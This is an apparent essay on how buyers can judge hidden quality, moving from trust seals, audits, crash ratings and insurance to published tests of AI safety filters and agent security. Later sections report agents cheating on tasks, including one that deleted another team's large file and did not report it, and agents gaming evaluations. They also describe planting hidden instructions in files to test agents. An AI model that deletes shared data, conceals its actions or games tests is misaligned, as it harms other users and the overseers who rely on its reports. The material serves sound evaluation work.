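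BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members were more often trustworthy. But only three members were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. Among sites with downloads or forms, Edelman's published estimate for the seal is negative. The stricter checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive for years on the reputation of its first members, because some visitors are slow to learn to ignore it. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Applying these results to earlier years assumes that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

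### Audits that the audited company pays for

Companies that buy software usually ask for more than a seal. Many demand a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes and tests a supplier's security controls. The supplier chooses and pays the auditor. Anderson reported a similar arrangement for certifying secure computer systems, in which sellers shopped around for the most lenient evaluator.

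A randomised trial of pollution audits shows how much the way auditors are hired, paid and checked can affect their reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it does show that auditors who knew how to measure correctly often hadn't done so when their clients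 chose and paid them.

In March 2026, anonymous former customers of Delve, a start-up that automates security compliance, accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleged that the company gave customers records of board meetings and tests that had never happened, and that its partner auditors signed whatever they received. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports the group examined were nearly identical. According to Development Corporate, Delve denied producing audit reports and said it supplied templates to independent, accredited auditors.

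Identical wording is weak evidence on its own, because honest auditors who share a template would also produce it. The claim about invented meetings is far more serious, but it comes from anonymous accusers, and Delve disputes their account. Either way, a customer would have had trouble noticing a problem, because each one normally sees a single report, which can look thorough. Only someone with hundreds of reports could see the repetition. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates like these are flawed, the companies that relied on them may themselves face legal liability.

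### Crash ratings and laboratory tests

Car buyers can't observe crash protection either, and few have enough crashes to learn about it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, buys cars, crashes them and publishes a rating for each. The maker of a weak car can get a good rating only by strengthening the car, so faking protection costs about as much as providing it. The insurers also pay many of the claims from real crashes, which gives them a reason to want accurate ratings.

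Crash-test ratings predict how well cars protect people in real crashes. In a 2011 analysis, IIHS researchers found that drivers of cars with the top rating in its side-impact test were 70% less likely to die when another vehicle hit them on the driver's side than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the type and weight of the car, which removes some of the difference between people who buy safe cars and people who don't. Unlike security tests, crash tests don't have to account for attackers who study the results and target the weak spots.

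Makers respond to the ratings, sometimes too narrowly. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side strikes a barrier. Just three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings, and makers then redesigned their cars. In 2016 the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating, and the IIHS then began to rate the passenger's side too. It is harder to establish how strongly buyers respond, because cars with better ratings also tend to be newer and better equipped in other ways. But since makers redesigned their cars to improve their ratings, they must have expected at least some buyers to consider them.

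Antivirus laboratories test security software much as the IIHS tests cars, and buyers can learn far more from tests like those that only 80 of 250 Android apps passed than from a star rating. But sellers can cheat more easily if they supply the copy for testing. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew that year's awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 after finding that the versions it submitted used a detection engine licensed from Bitdefender, and that this engine was switched off by default in the versions most of its customers used. Testers can avoid this problem by buying the product from a retailer, as the IIHS does.

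Some sellers have used contracts to keep test results from buyers. Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software, had licence terms that prohibited customers from publishing reviews or test results without its consent. It invoked them after the magazine Network World published an unfavourable review of its Gauntlet firewall. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a court ordered the company to stop using the terms. Buyers who read the licence could treat such a clause as a bad sign, because the seller of a strong product has less reason to fear publication, but this works only if sellers of strong products leave the clause out.

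### Labels on connected devices

Only people who look for laboratory reports see them, so several governments have tried putting labels on the box. In an experiment published in 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom to choose between hypothetical products such as security cameras and smart televisions. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a security label than one without, and for some products they would have paid about as much for the label as for extra features.

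These choices were hypothetical, and people may say they would pay more than they actually would. In an earlier experiment, Janice Tsai and colleagues used real purchases. When search results displayed a rating of each online shop's privacy, participants paid about 60 cents more on a purchase of around $15 to buy from a shop with a better rating. This supports the idea that people will pay for a quality they can't observe if someone shows it to them when they choose, though the experiment tested shops' privacy policies rather than the security of cameras.

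Friction can also affect these choices. In 2021, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 1,371 people how statements on a label would change their sense of risk and their willingness to buy a connected device. Statements meant to convey danger generally raised the perceived risk. But a statement that made a device seem safer didn't always make people more willing to buy it, sometimes because they expected the safer device to be less convenient. Better information about protection will therefore change only some purchases.

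When a label helps sell products, makers have a reason to fake it. Singapore's label has four levels, shown as stars. For the first two, the maker declares that its device meets the requirements, and for the upper two, a laboratory tests the device. A false declaration costs very little more than a true one unless someone checks it later. The maker of a weak device has to spend considerably more to get it past a laboratory, so the upper levels are better signals, but most shoppers probably won't know that the third star means a laboratory tested the device.

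### What security warranties cover

Warranties look promising in theory because the seller pays only when the product fails, so a warranty costs less to offer on a good product than on a bad one. A certificate costs money upfront however good the product is. Any company can also offer a warranty without waiting for a new law or a trustworthy certifier.

Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties*, examined 15 that came with real security products.

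| What the seller promised | Warranties |
|---|---|
| Repair or replace a defective product | 10 |
| Pay some of the buyer's own costs after an attack | 4 |
| Pay a ransom to attackers, and nothing else | 1 |
| Pay regulatory fines or compensate third parties | 0 |

Buyers can learn almost nothing about protection from the ten repair-or-replace warranties. A firewall that lets in every attack may have no defect that the seller would recognise, so a weak product costs its maker no more under such a warranty than a strong one. The other five warranties came closer to the theory, with maximum payments from $10,000 to $5 million depending on the product and the size of the buyer, but many had obligations or exclusions that reduced the chance of a payment. Most required the buyer to maintain and operate the product properly without defining what that meant. Woods and Moore conclude that the warranties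 transferred too little risk to correct the market. They did not examine prices, and a seller of weak products may have charged enough to cover the payments.

A customer who reads the exclusions also learns which attacks a product may not stop. A backup company refused to pay for break-ins through weak or stolen passwords. A company that reviewed source code would pay only if the attacker had used a known type of flaw, defined with the help of a list of 122. One seller of protection for individual computers cancelled its warranty unless the buyer gave up the right to change the product's settings, which shows that the seller didn't trust customers to configure it. Some terms made less sense. A company that monitored networks paid only for attacks by highly skilled groups, although ordinary attacks should be easier to detect.

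Woods and Moore therefore think these warranties are useful mainly because they discourage sellers from exaggerating. If an advertisement promises protection against all attacks but the warranty covers only one kind, the buyer knows to believe the warranty. The warranties in their sample covered only the buyer's own losses, so none would have helped the bookkeeper's clients, whose bank details are in her mailbox.

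### Account records and insurance claims

The bookkeeper would need about 366 years without a break-in to be 95% sure which of two login checks she has. Companies that run email services have millions of accounts and can compare break-ins directly, so their records provide some of the best evidence of what login codes do.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft researchers, 2023 | Business accounts with and without a second login step | 99.2% lower risk of a break-in |
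| The same, leaked passwords only | As above, for accounts whose passwords had leaked | 98.6% lower |
| Google, 2022 | Accounts after Google switched on a second step | 50% fewer break-ins |
| Marsh McLennan, 2023 | Companies with and without widespread use of a second step | About 29% lower risk of a successful attack |

These results differ so much partly because they measure different things. Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft compared accounts whose owners or employers had chosen to use a second step with accounts whose owners hadn't, so some other difference between the groups may have produced part of the result. People who turn on the second step may also choose better passwords, and their employers may have better security staff. The comparison of accounts with leaked passwords removes part of this problem, because a strong password no longer helps once a thief has it. The estimate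 barely changed in that comparison, which suggests that password quality explained little of it.

Google turned on the second step for more than 150 million people instead of letting them choose, which reduces this kind of confounding. It reported that break-ins among them fell by half. This is a smaller fall than Microsoft's, but Google already asked for extra proof of identity when a login looked suspicious. Its figure therefore measures the benefit of adding a routine check to that system, while Microsoft's is closer to the benefit of having a check instead of none. Google did not report a randomly chosen control group, so a general change in attacks could also have contributed to the fall.

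Protection also depends on who is attacking. In 2019, Periwinkle Doerfler and colleagues measured how well Google's extra checks stopped real attempts to take over accounts. A code sent by text message stopped all the automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 100%, 99% and 90%. An average over all accounts would mostly reflect automated attacks, so it would overstate the protection that a politician gets from a text message. The researchers also measured friction, and found that 38% of users in one test didn't have their phone to hand when Google asked for it.

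Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Organisations that used a second login step widely were 1.4 times less likely to have suffered a successful attack, which is the 29% in the table. The second step could still stop 99% of stolen-password attacks. If only 30% of a company's break-ins begin with a stolen password and the rest use other routes, such as faulty software, even a perfect login check would reduce the total by only 30%. Companies that applied secure settings to their computers automatically were more than five times less likely to suffer an attack. That figure probably overstates the effect of the settings, because a company organised enough to automate them is likely to do much else well. Clients also filled in the questionnaires themselves, and one that reported using a second step may have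 overlooked an old server without it.

Insurers have an advantage over most researchers because they see losses from many companies and lose money if they misjudge the causes. A discount for using a particular tool is therefore more credible evidence that the tool works than the seller's assurances, provided that the insurer based the discount on claims data and didn't just copy its competitors' questionnaire.

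### Certificates and insurance for AI agents

Similar institutions now exist for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched a certificate called AIUC-1 in 2025. Co-founder Rune Kvist said in Fortune (2025) that, like SOC 2, it lets a young company earn the trust of large customers. The certificate has more than 50 requirements, covering risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Schellman, the first outside auditor for the certificate, says that auditors collect evidence about a company's policies and controls, while AIUC tests the agent and decides whether to certify it. LRQA, another partner, says that certified companies undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

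The attacks could make AIUC-1 a good signal, because the maker of a weak agent would have to improve it to pass. But the maker controls much of the process. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the maker decides which agent, tools and data to submit. A customer may be using a version with more access than the one AIUC tested. The maker also chooses its auditor and can satisfy some of the safety and social harm requirements with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly what the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results.

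AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain a policy based on the certificate, after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Critics see a conflict of interest, because one company writes the rules, runs the tests, awards the certificate and profits from the policy. Zeltser compares this to the rating agencies that gave paying clients inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused harm.

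Their argument has the right form because it makes certifying a weak agent expensive, but how expensive depends on who pays the claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies using other insurers' capital. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earned $50,000 a year from a weak agent with an 8% chance of a $1 million claim. If AIUC paid the whole claim, it would expect to pay $80,000 and should refuse the certificate. If it paid only a tenth, it would expect to pay $8,000 and could profit from awarding the certificate. The insurers behind it would eventually object, but only after enough claims to show that the certificate was too easy to get.

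Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The table lists some of the products on the market and exclusions in force by mid-2026.

| Product or exclusion | What it does | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Pays if a model's performance falls below a guaranteed level | 2018 |
| Armilla AI Liability | Covers liability for AI errors, such as invented facts, up to $25 million | April 2025 |
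| AIUC AI Liability | Covers harm by certified agents, up to $50 million | July 2025 |
| Coalition Deepfake Response | Pays for responding to faked audio or video | December 2025 |
| W. R. Berkley exclusion | Removes AI from cover for directors and for professional errors | Filed late 2025 |
| Verisk exclusions | Standard wording for removing generative AI from general liability policies | January 2026 |

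Munich Re's policy shows that insurers can price some AI failures. But it covers a model's accuracy, which buyers could already judge best because they can measure it over thousands of decisions. A rare, expensive mistake by an agent is harder to insure and harder for the buyer to foresee. Liability insurance also pays only for harm that someone can claim for. If a chatbot helps a stranger commit fraud, the victim will seldom learn which chatbot it was, so the chatbot company's premium needn't reflect how well its misuse filter works.

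The exclusions are less informative than those in the security warranties. A backup company that excludes stolen passwords from its warranty reveals something about its product. An insurer that excludes all generative AI treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to buy better safeguards. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies for developing an AI insurance market that would speed up the technology's adoption.

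Leung and colleagues relied mostly on public descriptions, which may overstate what the contracts cover. Of the 1,430 combinations of threat and product they examined, 243 were described as covered, 91 as excluded, and 127 in ambiguous terms. They found no public position on the other 969. These counts do not measure how often insurers have paid.

Data on losses from AI are only beginning to accumulate. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI hardly appear. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. A count of lawsuits doesn't give a rate without the number of companies using AI, and it doesn't show which safeguards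 those companies had. Armilla has based its underwriting partly on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Such evaluations are useful, but they measure how a system behaves in a test, not the losses it causes its owner.

Many losses may also be hard to recognise. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate the total because other claims fall under policies for cyberattacks, company directors or general liability. AIUC's study *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, calls for the industry to collect incident data together. It found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in conventional policies, according to Rosanes's *Insurers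 face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC has an interest in this finding because it sells an alternative to those policies, but insurers can't disprove it if they don't record whether an agent was involved in a claim.

Even good claims records will take time to become useful. Suppose 2% of companies with one safeguard make a claim each year, compared with 1% of companies with a better one. By the formula used for the login checks, an insurer would need about 2,300 company-years with each safeguard to tell them apart. Developers may replace the underlying model several times before an insurer has collected that many. The formula assumes that losses occur independently, but many companies rely on the same few models. If one faulty model led to a thousand claims, they would count as little more than a single observation. Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product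 that covers the losses such a failure could cause across many insurers' customers at once.

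## What published tests of AI safeguards tell a buyer

Insurers may need years of claims to learn which AI safeguards work, but a company choosing a filter can read test results now. A claim such as "blocks 98% of attacks" can be accurate but of little use to the company, depending on which attacks the testers tried and what else the filter blocked.

### Operating points and trade-off curves

Most filters score each request for how harmful it looks and block every request that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The catch rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold make up the filter's operating point. Plotting these points for every threshold produces a trade-off curve, which engineers call an ROC curve.

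Neither the share of harmful requests a safeguard catches nor its false alarm rate means much alone. A program that blocked 85% of all requests at random would catch 85% of the harmful ones, and one that blocked nothing would never raise a false alarm.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) had language models score 62 malicious and 17 harmless instructions from InjecAgent, a public set of test cases for AI agents. Ray then set each model's threshold to keep its miss rate below a chosen limit. The table gives average results for two of the models.

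| Limit on the miss rate | Qwen2.5 7B: malicious caught | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless blocked | Llama 3.3 70B: malicious caught | Llama 3.3 70B: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 94% | 93% | 25% |
| 20% | 87% | 39% | 91% | 6% |
| 30% | 75% | 5% | 90% | 6% |

A company selling a filter based on the Qwen model could truthfully advertise a catch rate of 98% or a false-alarm rate of 5%, but none of these settings achieves both. With only 17 harmless instructions, Llama's 6% false-alarm rate amounts to about one mistaken block, so the table is more useful for showing how catch rates and false alarms trade off than for ranking the two models.

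Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. The two models had similar areas, 0.90 and 0.92, yet at the strictest setting Qwen blocked nearly four times as many harmless instructions as the other. Ray therefore argues that anyone who publishes a test should state the operating point as well as the area.

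The best point on a curve depends on how common harm is. If b is the base rate, the price of a stricter setting is

mistaken blocks per extra catch = [(1 − b) / b] × (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in catch rate)

Moving Qwen from the bottom row to the middle one raises its catch rate by 12 points and its false-alarm rate by 34 points. If one instruction in 1,000 is malicious, each extra catch comes with about 2,800 more mistaken blocks. That trade-off could be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not for one that sorts photographs.

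### One filter, two kinds of harm

Llama-Guard-3-8B is a filter from Meta that labels text "safe" or "unsafe". In a July 2026 test, Ray used it without adjusting its threshold, so each set of cases gave one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. On 60 hand-picked agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless actions. On 132 instructions from another public test, AgentDojo, it flagged 54% of the hostile instructions aimed at agents and 10% of the harmless ones. A buyer who saw only the 85% would expect it to miss about one attack in seven, but on AgentDojo it missed nearly half.

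Meta built the filter to detect harmful content, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. An instruction to forward an email or pay a bill contains no such content, and it may be hostile only because a stranger hid it in a web page. The AgentDojo cases also left out where each instruction came from, which made the task harder than it would be for a filter with access to the whole session.

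Another of Ray's experiments shows how much that information can matter. It used 123 pairs of cases with identical wording. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text. A model with 7 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) scored the untrusted instruction as riskier in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters gave both instructions the same score in 108 pairs, and the smallest model did so in all 123. A buyer therefore needs to know both what information the filter receives and what kind of harm the test covered.

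The samples were small. Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 19 of AgentDojo's 35 hostile instructions (54%), so its true catch rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. If about half of the 60 hand-picked actions were violations, chance would be unlikely to explain the whole gap between 85% and 54%.

### What happens when a filter joins a working agent

Ray tested how much harm filters prevent in practice by running a small agent through 949 tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material it read. The agent did the tasks first without a filter, then with each of two filters.

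| | No filter | 7B filter | 3B filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B filter stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of what the agent tried to do. The 7B filter caused much less friction, but its smaller reduction in successful attacks could have been due to chance.

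In 560 of the tasks, which involved office work such as email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without a filter. Users doing these tasks would have gained no protection from the 3B filter, which still blocked 85% of the agent's actions and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

A block can also change what the agent does next. When Ray repeated 389 of the tasks with and without the 3B filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it. In those five, blocking one action led the agent to take different steps that ended in a successful attack. A test that scores a fixed list of actions can't detect this, so buyers learn more from a test that runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the safeguard.

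### Accuracy scores and speed

Research papers often combine the two kinds of error in a score called F1. Expressed as a percentage, it is

F1 = 2 × correct blocks / (2 × correct blocks + mistaken blocks + misses)

F1 depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test. The filter in the earlier example, which catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, would score 94% on a test with 1,000 of each, but 3.5% on a million requests of which 100 are harmful.

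*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) lists an F1 score for Llama Guard 3 of 99% on HarmBench and 53% on ToxicChat. All 239 HarmBench requests in that comparison are harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a chatbot, most of them harmless, so it is much closer to what a company's filter would handle.

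Speed is a selling point in this research too. Some filters write out their reasoning before each verdict, which improves accuracy but keeps the user waiting. Sai and colleagues trained a filter called CoLaGuard to reason internally instead. They report that it is about as accurate as a version that writes out its reasoning, and 12.9 times faster. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach and gives accuracy and delay in the same table, which is the source of the figures below.

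| Filter | Average F1 | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B (writes out its reasons first) | 84.0% | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD-8B | 84.9% | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, lenient setting | 84.5% | 54 ms |
| ThinkGuard-8B (decides first, explains later) | 78.6% | 38 ms |

REALGUARD is one point more accurate than GuardReasoner and 14 times faster. A faster filter doesn't have to protect less, and readers can see that here because this table reports both speed and accuracy. The Qwen filter, which outputs no reasoning, comes within half a point of REALGUARD's accuracy at about the same speed.

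The Qwen filter also shows how an average can mislead. Its strict setting treats content in the "controversial" category as unsafe, while its lenient setting treats it as safe. The lenient setting had the higher F1 on users' requests (83.7% versus 76.6%), and the strict setting had the higher F1 on chatbots' answers (81.1% versus 78.8%). The lenient setting has the higher average, but the strict one is the better choice for a company that checks only answers.

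### Developers' figures for their own filters

Anthropic has published catch rates, refusals and computing overhead for two generations of the filters that guard its Claude models mainly against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

| | First generation (2025) | Second generation (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 prompts | Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
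| Effect on ordinary use | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | Filters refused 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The automated test included a run without the filters, so it measured protection directly. The filters stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The rise in refusals was about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

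Friction seems to have fallen between the two generations. At these rates, a million ordinary requests would have produced 3,800 extra refusals with the earlier filters and 500 with the later ones. It is harder to judge whether protection rose, because the automated success rate and the count of weaknesses that human testers found are different measures. Anthropic may well have improved both, but only the friction figures allow a rough comparison.

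A buyer can easily mistake results from different versions of a filter for results from one. Before releasing the 2025 figures, Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype, and in more than 3,000 hours they found no single approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the rise of 0.38 points was measured on a later version.

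Other developers have published less. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models caught 305 of the 309 conversations (98.7%) that testers had flagged as dangerous. OpenAI didn't give a false-alarm rate with this figure, so readers can't tell whether the monitor caught so many by also flagging many harmless conversations.

### Five things to check

| Question | Why it matters |
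|---|---|
| Who paid for the test? | A seller can publish the tests its product passes and keep quiet about the rest |
| Who chose the cases? | They may resemble what the product handles best |
| Had the developer seen the cases? | A filter can learn the test cases without getting better at anything else |
| Which version did the testers use? | Customers may get different settings or a different model |
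| How uncertain is the result? | A few cases, or many similar ones, can give a misleading rate |

Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access, even when it doesn't pay them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the way Anthropic allows independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Developers may also have seen the test cases. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the published tests of their behaviour. Fixed test sets also overstate protection against attackers who adapt, which Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says creates a false sense of security.

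The meaning of a test result can depend on which version of a model was tested. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the models can do without those safeguards, which helps a buyer judge how much a safeguard matters, but they don't show how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

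Uncertainty comes from the measuring tool as well as the number of cases. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of past tests for agents that had cheated. People confirmed every case NIST reported, but the search tool may have missed others. The agency therefore describes its figures as what the tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Most news coverage was about a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

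A cheating rate describes the agent, while a catch rate describes the safeguard around it. Buyers need both, because

harm that gets through = how often the agent misbehaves × the safeguard's miss rate

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. If a monitor caught 90% of Neon's cheating, Neon would still cheat undetected in 0.8% of runs, the same rate as Astra with no monitor.

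Other benchmarks in the tracker do test safeguards. Two of them measure how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

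Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra, but its safeguards broke only about two to four times as often, so the cheating rate is a poor substitute for the break rates. The break rates measure only how often safeguards fail to stop harmful requests, so a model that refused every chemistry question would score a perfect 0% on the chemical test.

The tracker does well on several of the five checks. Gray Swan writes the cases itself, keeps them private so they stay out of training data, and names the model release it tested. A company's own product may add filters or tools that the tests didn't include. Gray Swan also sells security products and services for AI, so buyers should read its independence policy and ask whether any of the developers it ranks are its customers.

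The cheating rates are averages over only 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. An agent that always cheated in one scenario, and never in the others, would score 4%, close to the 4.1% that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. One scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between Fable and Astra, but not for the 62.8% rate of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

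Companies can also rank differently on different tasks. In July 2026, AISI counted models' attempts to cheat in its tests of hacking skills. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% and 9.1% for two Anthropic models. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's best model did better than Anthropic's. The two sets of tests also used different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither shows which company's agents are more honest in general.

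### Guidance for developers and gaps in disclosure

In February 2025, AISI published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, its guidance on testing safeguards. Under this guidance, a developer should state which harms its safeguards must prevent and who might attempt them, then describe the safeguards and collect evidence that they are good enough. The developer should also plan how to reassess them after release and explain why all this evidence is sufficient.

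A developer that followed the guidance and published the results would answer many of a buyer's questions. Stating the harm in advance makes it harder to present a good result on hate speech as evidence about fraud, and reassessment accounts for changes between versions. But the guidance is mainly about whether safeguards are strong enough to prevent misuse. A developer could satisfy it with a filter that blocks many harmless requests, so a buyer would still have to ask for the false-alarm rate.

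Buyers of most AI agents have had no published safety test to check. The 2025 *AI Agent Index*, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of that year. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

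The previous edition found outside safety evaluations for fewer than 10% of 67 agents, compared with seven of the 30 (23%) here. The higher share may reflect progress or the choice of better-known products. Some developers probably run tests that they don't publish, so the index measures disclosure rather than safety. A developer that publishes a mediocre result can also look worse than a competitor that has a less safe agent but publishes nothing.

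## What evidence buyers of AI safeguards can realistically demand

Most developers of AI agents publish no safety tests, so a buyer who wants evidence about a safeguard often has to run a test or persuade the seller to provide one. How much evidence a buyer can get depends mainly on the buyer's size. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Buyer | Evidence within reach | Cost | Bargaining power |
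|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or small team | Published tests, a free trial, a few staged attacks on invented data | An afternoon | Can cancel |
| Mid-sized company | A trial on its own traffic, some contract terms | A few weeks of staff time and a tester's fee | Some, mostly before signing and at renewal |
| Large company or government | Secret tests of its own, hired attackers, a detailed safety argument from the developer | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Can negotiate the contract and sometimes the product |

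### An individual or small team

Suppose the bookkeeper sets up her own practice and wants an AI agent to organise her files. She has to accept the seller's standard contract, but she can look for a published test that gives both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for the version she would use. If there is none, she can spend an afternoon testing the agent on files about invented clients. She could run 50 ordinary tasks to see roughly how often it interrupts, then plant 20 traps, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to email the client list to a stranger. She should read the terms of service before testing, because some sellers may prohibit attempts to get past their safeguards.

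Twenty test attacks are enough to expose a very weak safeguard. One that misses half of them on average has about a one-in-a-million chance of stopping all 20. But one that misses a tenth will stop all 20 about 12% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't show that a safeguard is strong. If 15 practices each tried 20 different attacks and shared the results, they would learn much more, because they would have 300 cases.

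### An acceptance trial for a support agent

A mid-sized company can collect 300 cases without help from other buyers. Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent that handles 40,000 customer conversations a month and can look up orders, change delivery addresses and give refunds. The retailer is considering a filter that checks each conversation and blocks the agent's next step if it looks harmful. The figures in this example are invented.

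Before the trial, the seller has to commit to one version of the filter and one threshold. Otherwise the seller could use a lenient setting to measure false alarms and a strict one to measure how many attacks the filter catches. The retailer also puts in writing that the filter may block at most 1% of harmless conversations and must catch at least 85% of each kind of attack.

To measure false alarms, the retailer runs the filter on 3,000 past conversations chosen at random from several months. It removes customers' names or runs the filter on its own computers, so that the trial doesn't leak the data the filter is meant to protect. Staff read only the blocked conversations and decide which blocks were mistakes. The unblocked conversations may include a few harmful ones, but too few to change the result noticeably. The filter mistakenly blocks 15 of the 3,000, or 0.5%. Allowing for chance,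 the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.8%, or roughly 110 to 330 mistaken blocks a month.

The retailer's records don't contain enough real attacks to measure the catch rate, so somebody has to write test attacks. The seller shouldn't write them, because it knows which attacks its filter handles best. The retailer hires an outside tester, who works with the support staff because they know what dishonest customers try. The tester writes 100 requests for another customer's details, 100 attempts to get an undeserved refund, and 100 messages with instructions hidden in an attachment. The retailer runs all 300 on a copy of the agent that can't touch real accounts, once with the filter and once without.

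The filter catches 276 of the 300 attacks, or 92%. Without the filter, the agent refuses all but 90 of the attacks by itself, and adding the filter reduces the number that succeed to 10. The filter's protection is therefore 89%, because it prevents 80 of the 90 attacks that would otherwise succeed.

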